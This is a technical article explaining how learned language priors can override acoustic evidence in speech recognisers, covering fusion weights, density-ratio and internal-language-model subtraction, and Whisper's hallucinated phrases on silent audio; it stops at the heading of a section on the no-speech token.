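# When a Learned Prior Overrides the Evidence in Front of a Model

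## What does it mean for a learned prior to override the evidence?

Models that transcribe speech, describe photographs, read scanned pages or summarise long documents combine evidence with a learned prior. The evidence is the audio, image or text that the output is supposed to report. The prior is the probability the model assigns to an output before taking that input into account, and it comes from what was common in training. Usually the two agree, or the prior settles a detail that the input leaves open. The prior overrides the evidence when it decides the output even though the input supports a different one, or supports none. The output still reads well, so a person who sees only the text has little reason to doubt it.

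Speech recognition shows the problem most clearly because its researchers have long expressed the balance between prior and evidence as an explicit formula, and because the correct transcript of a recording in which nobody speaks is known to be empty.

### How a recogniser scores a transcript

Recognisers write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single letters. An encoder turns the audio into a sequence of internal numbers, and in many current systems an autoregressive decoder then writes the text one token at a time. "Autoregressive" means that the probability of each token depends on the tokens already written as well as on the audio. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

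p(y₁, …, yₙ | audio) = p(y₁ | audio) × p(y₂ | y₁, audio) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, audio)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the transcript's probability is their product, 0.36. Longer products soon become tiny, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, the log probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02. A total closer to zero means a more probable transcript. A special end token closes the text, so the decoder writes an empty transcript by putting that token first.

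During training, the penalty at each step is the negative log probability that the decoder gave to the correct token. The penalty shrinks when the token is easier to predict, whether from the audio or from the preceding words. The decoder therefore learns which words tend to follow which. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe it as "essentially a conditional language model". A language model gives probabilities to word sequences, and this one is conditional because it also takes in the audio.

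Bayes' rule separates the contribution of the sound from the contribution of the text:

p(text | audio) = p(audio | text) × p(text) / p(audio)

The recording is the same whichever transcript one considers, so p(audio) cannot change the ranking and drops out:

p(text | audio) ∝ p(audio | text) × p(text)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(text) is the prior. The likelihood, p(audio | text), is the probability of getting this recording if someone had spoken that text. It measures how strongly the evidence supports the text. *Speech Recognition Introduction* (Maas, 2025) describes the classic design, in which an acoustic model supplies the likelihood and a separate language model supplies the prior.

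Most newer recognisers are single networks that compute the left-hand side directly, with no identifiable part that holds the prior. The rule still applies to them. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2020) uses it to define an internal language model, the prior over text that a recogniser learns from its own training transcripts. Computing this prior exactly would require summing over every possible recording, so the paper approximates it by setting the acoustic part of the network's internal numbers to zero and checking which tokens the network still assigns high probability.

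### Why recognisers need a prior

In the sentence "I would like one too", the words "to", "too" and "two" sound identical, so the likelihood is the same for all three spellings and the choice depends entirely on the prior. Noise makes many more words hard to tell apart by sound. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe noisy recordings and gave the same recordings to several recognisers. The listeners reached a word accuracy of 85.6% (100% minus the percentage of word errors). Parakeet, a recogniser that takes its own earlier words into account, reached 95.0%, while wav2vec2, which does not, reached 70.2%. On clean speech, the two recognisers were within one percentage point of each other. Parakeet was also trained on far more noisy audio, so the prior can't explain the whole gap.

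The same mechanism can produce a wrong answer. Spelling correction uses the same formula, with a typed word in place of the audio. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the typo "acress", taking the prior from word counts in a corpus of 404 million words and the likelihood from counts of typing errors.

| Intended word | Likelihood of typing "acress" | Prior | Product × 10⁹ |
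|---|---|---|---|
| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |

A writer described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress". The evidence favours "actress" over "across" by 12.6 to 1, but the prior favours "across" by 12.9 to 1, so "across" narrowly wins. A better prior fixed the error. Once the language model took the neighbouring words into account, it favoured "actress" by more than 160 to 1. Weakening the prior would also have fixed this case, but it would have made the results worse in cases where a frequent word is the right guess.

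### Three ways for a prior to go wrong

A prior is harmful when the model gives it too much weight, when it does not fit the situation, or when the model has never learned to output nothing.

Suppose a recogniser's prior gives "thank you" a probability of 0.25, more than any other transcript, and gives the empty transcript 0.05. The numbers are invented, but the phrase is not. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that "thank you" made up 24.76% of the texts that OpenAI's recogniser Whisper wrote for sounds without speech. (That is a share of outputs, which is a different quantity from a prior.) Dividing Bayes' rule for one transcript by Bayes' rule for the other gives:

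p("thank you" | audio) / p(empty | audio) = [p(audio | "thank you") / p(audio | empty)] × [0.25 / 0.05]

The last bracket equals 5, so the recording must be more than 5 times as probable under the empty transcript as under "thank you" before the model outputs nothing. If it is only 4 times as probable, "thank you" still comes out 1.25 times as probable as silence, and the prior has overridden the evidence. If the recording is equally probable under every transcript, the likelihoods cancel and the result is the prior, with 0.25 for "thank you" and 0.05 for silence. A decoder that always takes the most probable transcript will then write "thank you" every time, even though its probability is only 0.25.

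The true ratio must be far higher than five to one, because people who say "thank you" hardly ever leave a silent recording. But the formula uses the ratio the model has learned, and a model trained on little or no silence may have learned a poor estimate.

Doubling the weight on the log of the prior squares its ratio, so the recording now has to outweigh a ratio of 25 to 1. *Myovox* (2026), a work on reading speech from the muscles of the face, describes the same danger in its glossary: if the acoustic score gets too little weight, "the language model overwhelms the evidence".

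A poor fit is harder to see, because the prior may have been accurate where the model learned it. If the same recogniser were used in an office where nine segments in ten contain no speech, the right prior for the empty transcript would be 0.9, high enough to favour that transcript without any evidence from the audio, but the model would still use 0.05. Networks that learn sound and text together are prone to this problem. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* that these networks' scores depend strongly on the language of the training domain, which causes trouble when the model moves to a different domain. A similar problem occurs with rare words. Jurafsky and Martin warn that basic spelling correctors tend to replace correct but unusual names with more frequent words.

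The last failure comes from a low prior on the empty transcript. If nearly every training clip came with some text, the end token hardly ever came first in training, so the model learned that an empty transcript is very unlikely. With a prior of 0.0001, the recording would have to favour the empty transcript by more than 2,500 to 1. As the prior approaches zero, the required ratio keeps growing, until even a silent recording can't provide enough evidence.

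### Mishearing, hallucination and answering from memory

"Override" names a cause. The resulting text can look quite different from case to case, and the usual terms describe how it looks.

A mishearing resembles what the speaker said, as when "the sky" becomes "this guy". Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example of "millimeter" becoming "miller made her" while the rest of the sentence was almost unchanged. By contrast, they define a hallucination as a transcript that is "semantically unrelated to the source utterance, yet still fluent and coherent". In their example, a remark that a Captain Lake did not look like a London dandy was transcribed as a conversation between an Annabel and her Aunt Rachel. From here on, "hallucination" means fluent output with no basis in the input, a slightly broader definition that also covers silence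 and images. Prior-driven confabulation is hallucination whose content comes from what is common in training.

Frieske and Shi deliberately produced an obvious case. They added incorrect examples to a training set of audiobooks by pairing many different recordings with the same few unrelated sentences. Most of the resulting model's hallucinations repeated those sentences word for word. Their other models only occasionally copied names or terms from the training text, so one cannot always trace an invented sentence to a source.

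The definition is hard to apply. To find hallucinations automatically, Frieske and Shi looked for transcripts that had many wrong words, read fluently and scored below 0.2 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the correct text, a cut-off they chose from their own data. Barański and colleagues agree that a hallucination lacks a phonetic or semantic connection to what was said, but object that such connections are difficult to estimate. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates the difficulty. Whisper turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Ginjala and colleagues class this as a fabrication, and the original meaning is lost. Yet "grow sea" and "go and see" sound alike, so the error could also be a mishearing that the decoder then completed with a common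 phrase.

Barański and colleagues avoid the difficulty by testing only audio without speech, where any transcribed words are hallucinations. They also count repetition loops, in which the decoder writes the same words over and over, as hallucinations, while Frieske and Shi classify them separately. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Answering from memory is a separate case because there is no input. For example, a user asks a model to describe an attached photograph but forgets to attach it, and the model describes one anyway. Unlike a silent recording, which is evidence that nobody spoke, a missing photograph provides no evidence, so the description comes from training and the wording of the request. Answering from memory is fine when the question is about the capital of France, but it is a failure when the task is to report an input.

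### Word error rate and the families of recognisers

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate. It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides the total by the number of words in the reference, the correct transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Jurafsky and Martin's example has six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions against a reference of 13 words, for a word error rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. The rate can pass 100% because insertions have no upper limit. In tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, repetition loops lowered Whisper's word accuracy to as little as −2061%, an error rate of 2161%. The reference for a silent recording has no words, so the formula divides by zero and tests on silence need another measure, such as the share of recordings for which the model outputs any text.

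Word error rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Frieske and Shi trained one model on extra pairs of unrelated recordings and sentences, each used once, and another on a handful of such pairs repeated many times. When they put a burst of noise at the start of each recording, the first model hallucinated more, while the second tended to fall into loops. Without added noise, their average word error rates were 13.9% and 15.4%, against 11.4% for a model with clean training data, so someone choosing between the two by word error rate would have picked the one that hallucinated more.

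Four families of recogniser come up repeatedly, and they differ in where the prior sits.

- Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each short slice of audio with a letter or a special blank, then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. It chooses each label independently of the others, so it learns no language model of its own, and an all-blank output gives it a natural way to write nothing.
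- A transducer keeps the blank but adds a small network that reads the tokens written so far. It combines that network's output with the encoder's at every step, which gives it a prior over text while it still moves through the audio in order.
- An encoder-decoder, such as Whisper, lets an autoregressive decoder consult the whole encoded recording at every token and stops when the decoder writes the end token. Its language model is implicit, learned from the transcripts that came with its training audio.
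- An LLM-based recogniser, as *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) describes the design, joins a pretrained speech encoder to a pretrained large language model that serves as the decoder. Much of its prior therefore comes from text that never had a recording attached.

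## What does the weight on a language model do in speech recognition?

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, each with an exponent of 1. Engineers who built recognisers on the rule found that this worked badly, so they raised the prior to a higher power, which they chose by trial. Later systems kept some form of this weight. The weight sets how much acoustic evidence a rare phrase needs for the recogniser to choose it over a common one.

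### Why the theoretical weight of 1 failed

Before neural networks took over, the standard recogniser was a hidden Markov model. It describes speech as a chain of states, typically three for each speech sound. Each state produces frames, short slices of audio that usually start 10 milliseconds apart. The program looks for the text with the highest value of

p(audio | text) × p(text)^κ

The exponent κ is the language-model scale. Wegmann and Gillick note in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) that all practical systems of this kind use one. Common values are between 5 and 15.

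The scale has to be that large because a hidden Markov model counts the same evidence many times. It treats the frames from a given state as independent, but a vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds yields ten frames that sound almost alike. Suppose each frame favours "ship" over "sheep" by 2 to 1. If the ten frames were independent, together they would favour "ship" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If they are near copies, they carry little more information than one frame, and the correct ratio is close to 2 to 1. Taking the tenth root of the likelihood would remove the excess. Raising the prior to the tenth power instead ranks the transcripts in the same order, because only the ratio of the two exponents matters. A scale of 10 therefore corrects for the repeated evidence, and doesn't mean that the engineers trusted the language model ten times as much as the sound.

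Wegmann and Gillick found good evidence for this explanation by accident. They generated artificial speech from a hidden Markov model, so the frames really were independent, and trained a recogniser on it. Ordinary training should have been close to optimal on such data, yet further training to separate right transcripts from wrong ones lowered the error rate again. This happened because they had mistakenly kept the usual raised scale, although the artificial frames needed no correction. The language model was therefore too strong, and the extra training compensated by changing the acoustic scores.

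Engineers kept the scale, although in principle a better acoustic model would have made it unnecessary. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013), a survey talk, lists the independence of frames as one of three assumptions that had long caused concern but that no one had managed to improve on.

Raising the weight on the prior also changes the length of the transcripts. Each additional word multiplies the prior by a number below 1. If a language model gave 10,000 words equal probability, each word would lower the log probability by 9.2, or by 92 with a weight of 10. This biases the program toward a few long words over many short ones. To offset this, engineers added another adjustable number, a bonus or penalty for each word.

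### Shallow fusion

End-to-end recognisers, the single networks that compute p(text | audio) directly, learn about language only from transcripts that came with recordings. Kannan, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model*, put the training set for Google's Voice Search at about 15 million utterances, while the strong language models of the time learned from a billion words or more. Shallow fusion brings in such a model without retraining the recogniser. It adds the two log probabilities while the recogniser is writing:

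score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ log p_LM(y) + β|y|

Here x is the audio, y is a candidate transcript and |y| is its length in tokens. The fusion weight λ serves the same purpose as the old language-model scale, and β is a length reward added for each token. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020) point out in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* that this sum has no clear interpretation in probability theory.

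An example with invented numbers shows what λ does. A speaker says a rare phrase that scores −10 on sound and −9 on language. A common phrase that sounds similar scores −13 on sound and −5 on language. Both phrases have the same number of tokens, so the length reward doesn't affect the comparison. The example assumes for now that the recogniser's own score reflects only the sound.

| Fusion weight λ | Correct rare phrase | Wrong common phrase | Winner |
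|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −13 | correct |
| 0.5 | −14.5 | −15.5 | correct |
| 0.75 | −16.75 | −16.75 | tie |
| 1 | −19 | −18 | wrong |

The correct phrase leads by 3 on sound, and the wrong one leads by 4 on language. The wrong phrase wins once λ exceeds 0.75, the lead on sound divided by the lead on language. This threshold differs for each pair of phrases. If the speaker had used an even rarer name, which trailed by 8 on language, the override would begin at 0.375. A single λ for all speech is therefore a compromise, because a weight high enough for the prior to correct some phrases can make it override others that were correct on sound.

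Researchers choose λ and β by transcribing a held-out set of recordings with many pairs of values and keeping the pair with the lowest word error rate. The best λ depends on β. In McDermott and colleagues' trials, it was 0.25 when β was 0.4 and 0.35 when β was 0.7. Trying every combination takes a lot of computation when there is a third number to set, so Zheng, An and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Language Model Integration for Transducer based Speech Recognition*, adjusted one number at a time, halving its range at each step, until no change improved the results.

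Shallow fusion helps when the weight is well chosen. Kannan and colleagues used it to lower the word error rate on Voice Search from 7.7% to 7.0%. On read newspaper text, where the recogniser had far fewer transcripts to learn from, the rate fell from 10.3% to 6.9%. Their 1.1-gigabyte language model also did slightly better on Voice Search than an 80-gigabyte model based on counts of word sequences, which reached 7.2%.

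### What happens when the weight is wrong

The most direct damage is missing text in the transcript. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (Chorowski and Jaitly, 2016) lists the scores of several candidate transcripts for one recording of a 15-word sentence. The last column applies a language model weight of λ = 0.5, the paper's typical value, with no reward for length.

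| Candidate transcript | Recogniser | Language model | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct 15 words | −34.5 | −108.5 | −88.75 |
| the sentence without its beginning | −19.9 | −64.6 | −52.2 |
| "chase is nigeria's registrar" | −31.2 | −40.6 | −51.5 |
| "chase's nature is register" | −20.3 | −37.8 | −39.2 |
| nothing | −12.5 | −3.5 | −14.25 |

The empty transcript outscored the correct transcript by 22 even before fusion, so the language model didn't cause the problem. Adding it widened the gap to 74.5, because each word lowers a transcript's probability and an empty transcript has no words. Often, the program didn't choose the empty transcript only because its search considered few candidates. When Chorowski and Jaitly let it consider more, the transcripts became less complete.

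A length reward pays for the missing words, but it pays for any words, including ones that nobody said. McDermott and colleagues' best setting for shallow fusion was λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6. With those values, a token gains more from the reward than it loses to the language model whenever

0.3 × log p + 0.6 > 0

which holds for any p above e⁻², or about 0.135. A stock phrase whose tokens are each more predictable than that collects a net bonus whatever the audio contains. The recogniser's own score has to outweigh the bonus. Chorowski and Jaitly did find that rewarding length produced more inserted words and a worse overall error rate than their alternative, a coverage term.

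A coverage term rewards a transcript according to how much of the recording the decoder has attended to. At every token, a decoder with attention divides its attention among the stretches of encoded audio. Chorowski and Jaitly added up the attention each stretch received and gave a single reward for each stretch whose total passed a threshold, so repeating words over the same audio added nothing more. With this term and a language model, their error rate on newspaper text was 6.7%, compared with 10.7% for the same kind of recogniser without either. Kannan and colleagues used a similar term for the same reason, that it is less prone to produce "babbling" than a plain reward for length.

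A weight that suits one kind of speech can also harm recognition of another. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested a recogniser trained on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services. The researchers chose λ using phone calls and applied it to five other kinds of recording. They then chose λ separately for each kind using the test recordings themselves, which gives a best case that no real user could reach. The table shows word error rates in per cent.

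| Test set | No added language model | λ chosen on phone calls | λ chosen on each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 8.37 | 7.74 | 7.74 |
| Meetings | 16.07 | 18.99 | 15.97 |
| Voice search | 12.35 | 12.27 | 11.97 |
| Keyboard dictation | 7.56 | 7.92 | 7.54 |
| Email dictation | 17.67 | 17.85 | 16.74 |
| Common Voice, a public collection | 11.75 | 12.35 | 11.33 |
| Average | 11.43 | 11.78 | 11.00 |

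The weight from phone calls gave worse results than no added language model on four of the six sets and on average. The language model's training text covered all six kinds of speech, so unfamiliar text can't explain the worse results. On meetings, the ideal weight improved the result by only a tenth of a point, while the wrong one worsened it by almost three.

These averages don't show which words the recogniser got wrong. In the worked example it misses the rare phrase, but "rare" means rare in the language model's text, and a developer can change that. Contextual biasing raises the scores of words that a user or situation makes likely, such as the names in a phone's contact list. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Apple whose language model favours names and, for virtual-assistant requests, adapts to the user's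 personal content. On those requests, adding the language model cut the word error rate from 8.33% to 3.63%, a much larger gain than on ordinary dictation, where the rate fell from 4.18% to 3.30%.

Biasing can also cause the opposite error, in which a rare word displaces a common one. Suppose a user says "play some more" and has a contact called Sam Moore. Without biasing, the right transcript scores −8 and "play Sam Moore" scores −12. A bonus of 5 for listed names raises the wrong transcript to −7, so the recognizer chooses it. The bonus applies whenever a listed name is a candidate, so a longer list creates more chances of a false match. Finding such errors requires recordings in which nobody says a listed name. Lei and colleagues tested on synthetic speech with a name in every utterance, and adding the language model lowered the error rate from 20.29% to 13.7%. Their test measures how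 often biasing recovers names, but it can't measure how often biasing inserts a name that nobody said.

### Counting the prior twice

The worked example assumed that the recogniser's own score reflects only the sound. For an end-to-end recogniser, that is false, because p(y | x) already contains the internal language model. Lei and colleagues write out what shallow fusion then adds up, leaving aside the length reward:

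log p(x | y) + log p_internal(y) + λ log p_LM(y)

The internal prior has a fixed weight of 1, and λ controls only the external prior. Fusion therefore adds a second prior to the first, so the sound makes up a smaller share of the total. This helps explain why fusion weights for neural recognisers are usually well below 1, while the old scales were 5 or more.

If the internal prior has the same language scores as before, the correct phrase now totals −10 − 9 = −19 and the common one −13 − 5 = −18, so the wrong phrase wins even without an added language model. Adding one with λ = 0.3 and the same preferences widens its lead from 1 to 2.2. The remedy is to subtract some of the internal prior. Subtracting half of it from the original totals gives −19 + 4.5 = −14.5 for the correct phrase and −18 + 2.5 = −15.5 for the common one, so the correct phrase wins again.

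Lei and colleagues got a similar result by adding a second acoustic model, which gives the acoustic evidence more weight. Suppose the second model gave our two phrases the same scores as the first and had a weight of 0.5. The totals would be −15 − 9 = −24 and −19.5 − 5 = −24.5, so the correct phrase would win again. On the virtual-assistant requests, adding the second model lowered the error rate from 3.63% to 3.11%. But it only re-ranked a list of finished transcripts, so it could not recover a name that was missing from all of them.

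### Subtracting a model of the old domain

The density ratio method derives the subtraction from Bayes' rule. Call the speech on which the recogniser trained the source domain, and the speech on which someone wants to use it the target domain. In the source domain,

p_source(x | y) = p_source(y | x) × p_source(x) / p_source(y)

and the same equation holds in the target domain with every "source" replaced by "target". McDermott and colleagues assume that a given sentence sounds alike in both domains, so the two likelihoods on the left are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and dropping the terms that depend only on the audio gives

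p_target(y | x) ∝ p_source(y | x) × p_target(y) / p_source(y)

The fraction at the end gives the method its name. It takes out the prior that suited the old domain and puts in one that suits the new. Taking logs and allowing adjustable weights turns this into a score:

score(y) = log p_source(y | x) + λ_t log p_target(y) − λ_s log p_source(y) + β|y|

The first term comes from the recogniser. The two priors come from separate language models, one trained on the recogniser's own transcripts and the other on text from the target domain.

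In the earlier example of the quiet office, the ratio for the empty transcript is 0.9/0.05, which would multiply the probability of silence by 18 and lower that of everything else. McDermott and colleagues' program doesn't do this, because their recogniser is a transducer and the program adds language-model scores only when it writes a real token, leaving the blank's score unchanged. As built, the method corrects the recogniser's word probabilities but has no term that directly raises the probability of silence.

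The transducer was trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube video and tested on Voice Search queries. The source language model learned from the transcripts of that video, about 3 billion tokens. The target language model learned from 21 million Voice Search transcripts without their audio.

The language of the two domains differs a good deal. On Voice Search text, the YouTube model had a perplexity of 36.5, compared with 11.1 for the Voice Search model. A perplexity of 10 means that a language model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. The next table gives the transducer's errors on Voice Search as a percentage of the reference words.

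| Method | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added language model | 9.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Shallow fusion | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Density ratio, λ_t = λ_s | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Density ratio, separate weights | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

Even at its best weight, shallow fusion removed many wrong words but left more words missing (deletions). With separate weights, the density ratio removed as many wrong words, returned deletions to their starting level and cut insertions by more than a quarter. It did this without a length reward, since its best values of β were slightly negative and therefore applied a small penalty for each token.

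The choice of weight also mattered less. With β at −0.3 and equal weights on the two language models, every weight the researchers tried from 0.3 to 0.8 beat the best shallow fusion setting on the tuning recordings. The theoretical value of 1 failed again, with an error rate of 16.31% against 13.09% at 0.5. McDermott and colleagues call the need for such weights a clear weakness of their method. They suspect that the prior inside the transducer is weaker than the separate model they subtract in its place.

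Training on some real audio from the target domain helps as much as the subtraction. Ten hours of Voice Search recordings lowered the transducer's word error rate to 12.5% without any fusion, and adding the density ratio lowered it further to 10.1%. With 21,000 hours of recordings, the density ratio's gain was only 0.4 percentage points, from 7.8% to 7.4%.

### Reading the prior out of the recogniser itself

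A separate source model may be a poor match for the prior a recogniser has learned, so internal language model estimation measures that prior inside the recogniser. Meng and colleagues did this by setting the encoder's contribution to zero. Before a network produces probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score. If that score were the sum of a part due to the audio and a part due to the preceding text, removing the audio would leave exactly the part due to the text. Real networks pass the combined signal through further non-linear steps, so the result is an approximation. For a transducer, the method also discards the blank token and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

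The score has the same form as the density ratio, with the recogniser's own text-only output in place of p_source(y). Meng and colleagues tested it with two recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of Microsoft speech, which contained no audiobooks. The recognisers transcribed LibriSpeech, a public collection of books read aloud, with the help of an external language model trained on more than 800 million words of book text. The table gives word error rates in per cent on the clean and the harder test recordings.

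| Method | Transducer, clean | Transducer, harder | Encoder-decoder, clean | Encoder-decoder, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added language model | 8.97 | 20.23 | 8.61 | 22.04 |
| Shallow fusion | 7.53 | 18.88 | 5.33 | 13.39 |
| Density ratio | 6.74 | 18.07 | 5.09 | 12.86 |
| Internal language model estimation | 6.36 | 17.01 | 4.87 | 12.31 |

Measuring the prior inside the network worked better than training a stand-in for it in all four columns. For the clean transducer results, the best weight λ on the book language model was 0.12 with shallow fusion, and it rose to 0.30 when the internal prior was subtracted at a weight of 0.14. The recogniser could use more of the book language model because the subtraction had removed some of the prior it learned from dictation and voice search.

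The measured priors look surprisingly weak, though. On text like the recognisers' training transcripts, the internal language model had a perplexity of 99.4 in the transducer and 796.7 in the encoder-decoder, while a separate language model trained on the same transcripts reached 30.1. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity of about 4,000. Either the recognisers had learned little about word order, or silencing the encoder is a poor way to measure what they had learned.

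### Is a silenced encoder a fair test?

Outside this procedure, a decoder may never receive a vector of zeros from its encoder, so its output when given one may be weak evidence of the prior it applies when transcribing speech. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this problem is in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*. They froze a trained encoder-decoder and replaced the zeros with the output of a small added network. This network took only the decoder's internal state as input and was trained to make the decoder predict the training transcripts as well as possible.

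| Type of encoder | Perplexity, zeros | Perplexity, learned input | Error rate, shallow fusion | Error rate, zeros | Error rate, learned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 387 | 235 | 8.75% | 7.97% | 6.88% |
| Transformer | 6,247 | 428 | 7.44% | 7.11% | 5.99% |
| Conformer | 3,271 | 463 | 7.61% | 7.61% | 6.41% |

The perplexities come from recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, while the error rates come from recognisers of the same design trained on 18,000 hours of other speech and tested on LibriSpeech. With a vocabulary of 7,000 tokens, a perplexity of 6,247 is barely better than guessing evenly among them. The recurrent encoder was affected least, and Liu and colleagues found that this was because its outputs were spread evenly around zero. For the conformer, tuning set the weight of the zero-based estimate to 0, so nothing was subtracted and the method was plain shallow fusion.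 The objection therefore holds for the newer encoder designs, Transformers and conformers, which have since largely replaced recurrent encoders.

Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021) had looked for a better input before Liu and colleagues did. In *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*, they argued that part of what the encoder sends is the same for every recording, and that this constant part belongs to the prior. They therefore replaced the zeros with the encoder's average output over the training data. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) describes a similar choice for a transducer, with the average taken over each recording separately. Zeineldeen and colleagues also trained a very small recurrent network to supply the missing input from the preceding tokens. When they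 moved a recogniser from audiobooks to TED talks, shallow fusion gave an error rate of 19.3%, zeros 18.3%, the average encoder output 17.5% and the small network 16.9%.

Another option is to change the recogniser so that silencing its encoder does no harm. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) proposes training the decoder to transcribe speech and also to predict text with the audio removed, so that its training covers the case where the encoder is silenced.

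Low perplexity doesn't prove that a method has found the right prior. Training an input to minimise perplexity makes the decoder as good a language model as it can be, which may be better than the one it uses when transcribing speech. Zheng and colleagues tested three estimates of the prior on a transducer trained and tested on audiobooks. A separate neural model had a perplexity of 24.7, the transducer without its audio input 50.2, and a bigram model, which looks back only one token, 100.9. Their average error rates were nearly the same, at 3.00%, 2.99% and 3.01% respectively. When Zheng and colleagues moved a Mandarin recogniser to a new domain, the bigram model gave the lowest error rate on the test set, 5.33%, against 5.65% for the neural model and 5.56% for shallow fusion. They conclude that a transducer's prior covers little more than which tokens tend to appear next to each other,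 and that subtracting a stronger model removes knowledge the transducer never had.

Researchers also disagree about whether the subtraction is worthwhile when the domain stays the same. In Zheng and colleagues' tests without a change of domain, the best weight on the internal prior was close to zero. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues found in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) that the zero-based estimate gave slightly worse results than shallow fusion in Mandarin and Japanese, and that running the decoder twice nearly halved its speed. They restored the speed by using a single language model that learns the difference between the external and internal priors in advance. In Liu and colleagues' tests within one domain, LibriSpeech, however, the subtraction reduced the conformer's error rate from 5.8% with shallow fusion to 5.11%. Chorowski and Jaitly had tried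 a constant learned input for newspaper text in 2016 and saw no consistent benefit.

Subtracting the internal prior doesn't remove the need for tuning either. In the 2021 experiment with phone calls and meetings, subtraction with weights chosen on phone calls gave an error rate of 17.98% on meetings, against 16.07% with no added language model. Meng and colleagues therefore moved the fusion into training, so that the recogniser would adapt to fixed weights. They set the external weight to 0.25 and the internal one to 0.05, let the recogniser produce several transcripts under those weights, and trained it to reduce the expected number of word errors among them. With the same two weights for all six test sets, the average error rate was 10.43%, and the rate on meetings fell to 15.87%.

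Zeineldeen and colleagues tried to keep a recogniser from acquiring a strong prior by shrinking its decoder to a tenth of its width. With shallow fusion, this raised the error rate on difficult audiobook recordings from 6.81% to 7.57%. Limiting the decoder's context worked better. On telephone speech, a decoder limited to the last three tokens had a higher error rate than a full-context decoder when each was used alone (14.6% against 13.8%), but both reached 13.0% after fusion and subtraction.

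### When the language model is the decoder

These methods date from 2016 to 2023 and suit a recogniser with a separate, fairly small language model, such as the 58-million-parameter external model that Meng and colleagues used. In an LLM-based recogniser, the large language model's own prior is part of p(y | x) and has the fixed weight of 1 that Lei and colleagues identified for internal priors. A developer has no λ to lower unless they add a second model or a subtraction.

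The density ratio, as McDermott and colleagues built it, is hard to apply to a speech recognizer based on a large language model, because the source text would have to include all the model's pretraining text. Internal language model estimation carries over more easily. A large language model is pretrained on text without audio, so removing the audio should disrupt it less than replacing the audio with zeros disrupts a decoder trained only to transcribe speech. The estimate would still need checking, because later training on recordings may have changed how the model behaves without them. Contrastive decoding applies the same subtraction to models that take images and text as input.

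## Why do speech recognisers write sentences when nobody is speaking?

Whisper, the recogniser OpenAI released in September 2022, has no separate language model and therefore no fusion weight to turn down. Its prior comes from its training transcripts, which OpenAI collected from the web. On recordings without speech it often writes "thank you" or "thanks for watching", and the second phrase strongly suggests that some of those transcripts were captions from online videos.

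### What Whisper learned from web captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) built the training set for *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* from 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online. They removed transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those written entirely in capitals. They then cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each segment with whatever part of the transcript fell within it.

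People write captions for viewers and often include text that nobody says. Radford and colleagues saw the effect of this early on, when Whisper kept predicting the names of speakers. Many transcripts label who is talking, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals a name, so the predictions were almost always wrong. A short round of further training on transcripts without such labels stopped this. The researchers also inspected sources with high error rates and found many transcripts that covered only part of the recording or were out of sync with it.

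Subtitle credits can cause a similar problem. Suppose a video ends with 30 seconds of music while the caption file shows the name of the group that wrote the subtitles. Training then pushes the decoder to assign that credit a high probability when the input is music. After enough such segments, the model treats music without speech as evidence for a credit. In terms of Bayes' rule, the captions have distorted the learned likelihood as well as the prior, because the model has learned that certain phrases often accompany recordings without speech.

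*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation, that silence, noise and music in the training data may have been paired with arbitrary text. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the phrases Whisper produces. Nobody has published a count of such segments in the training set.

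### The no-speech token

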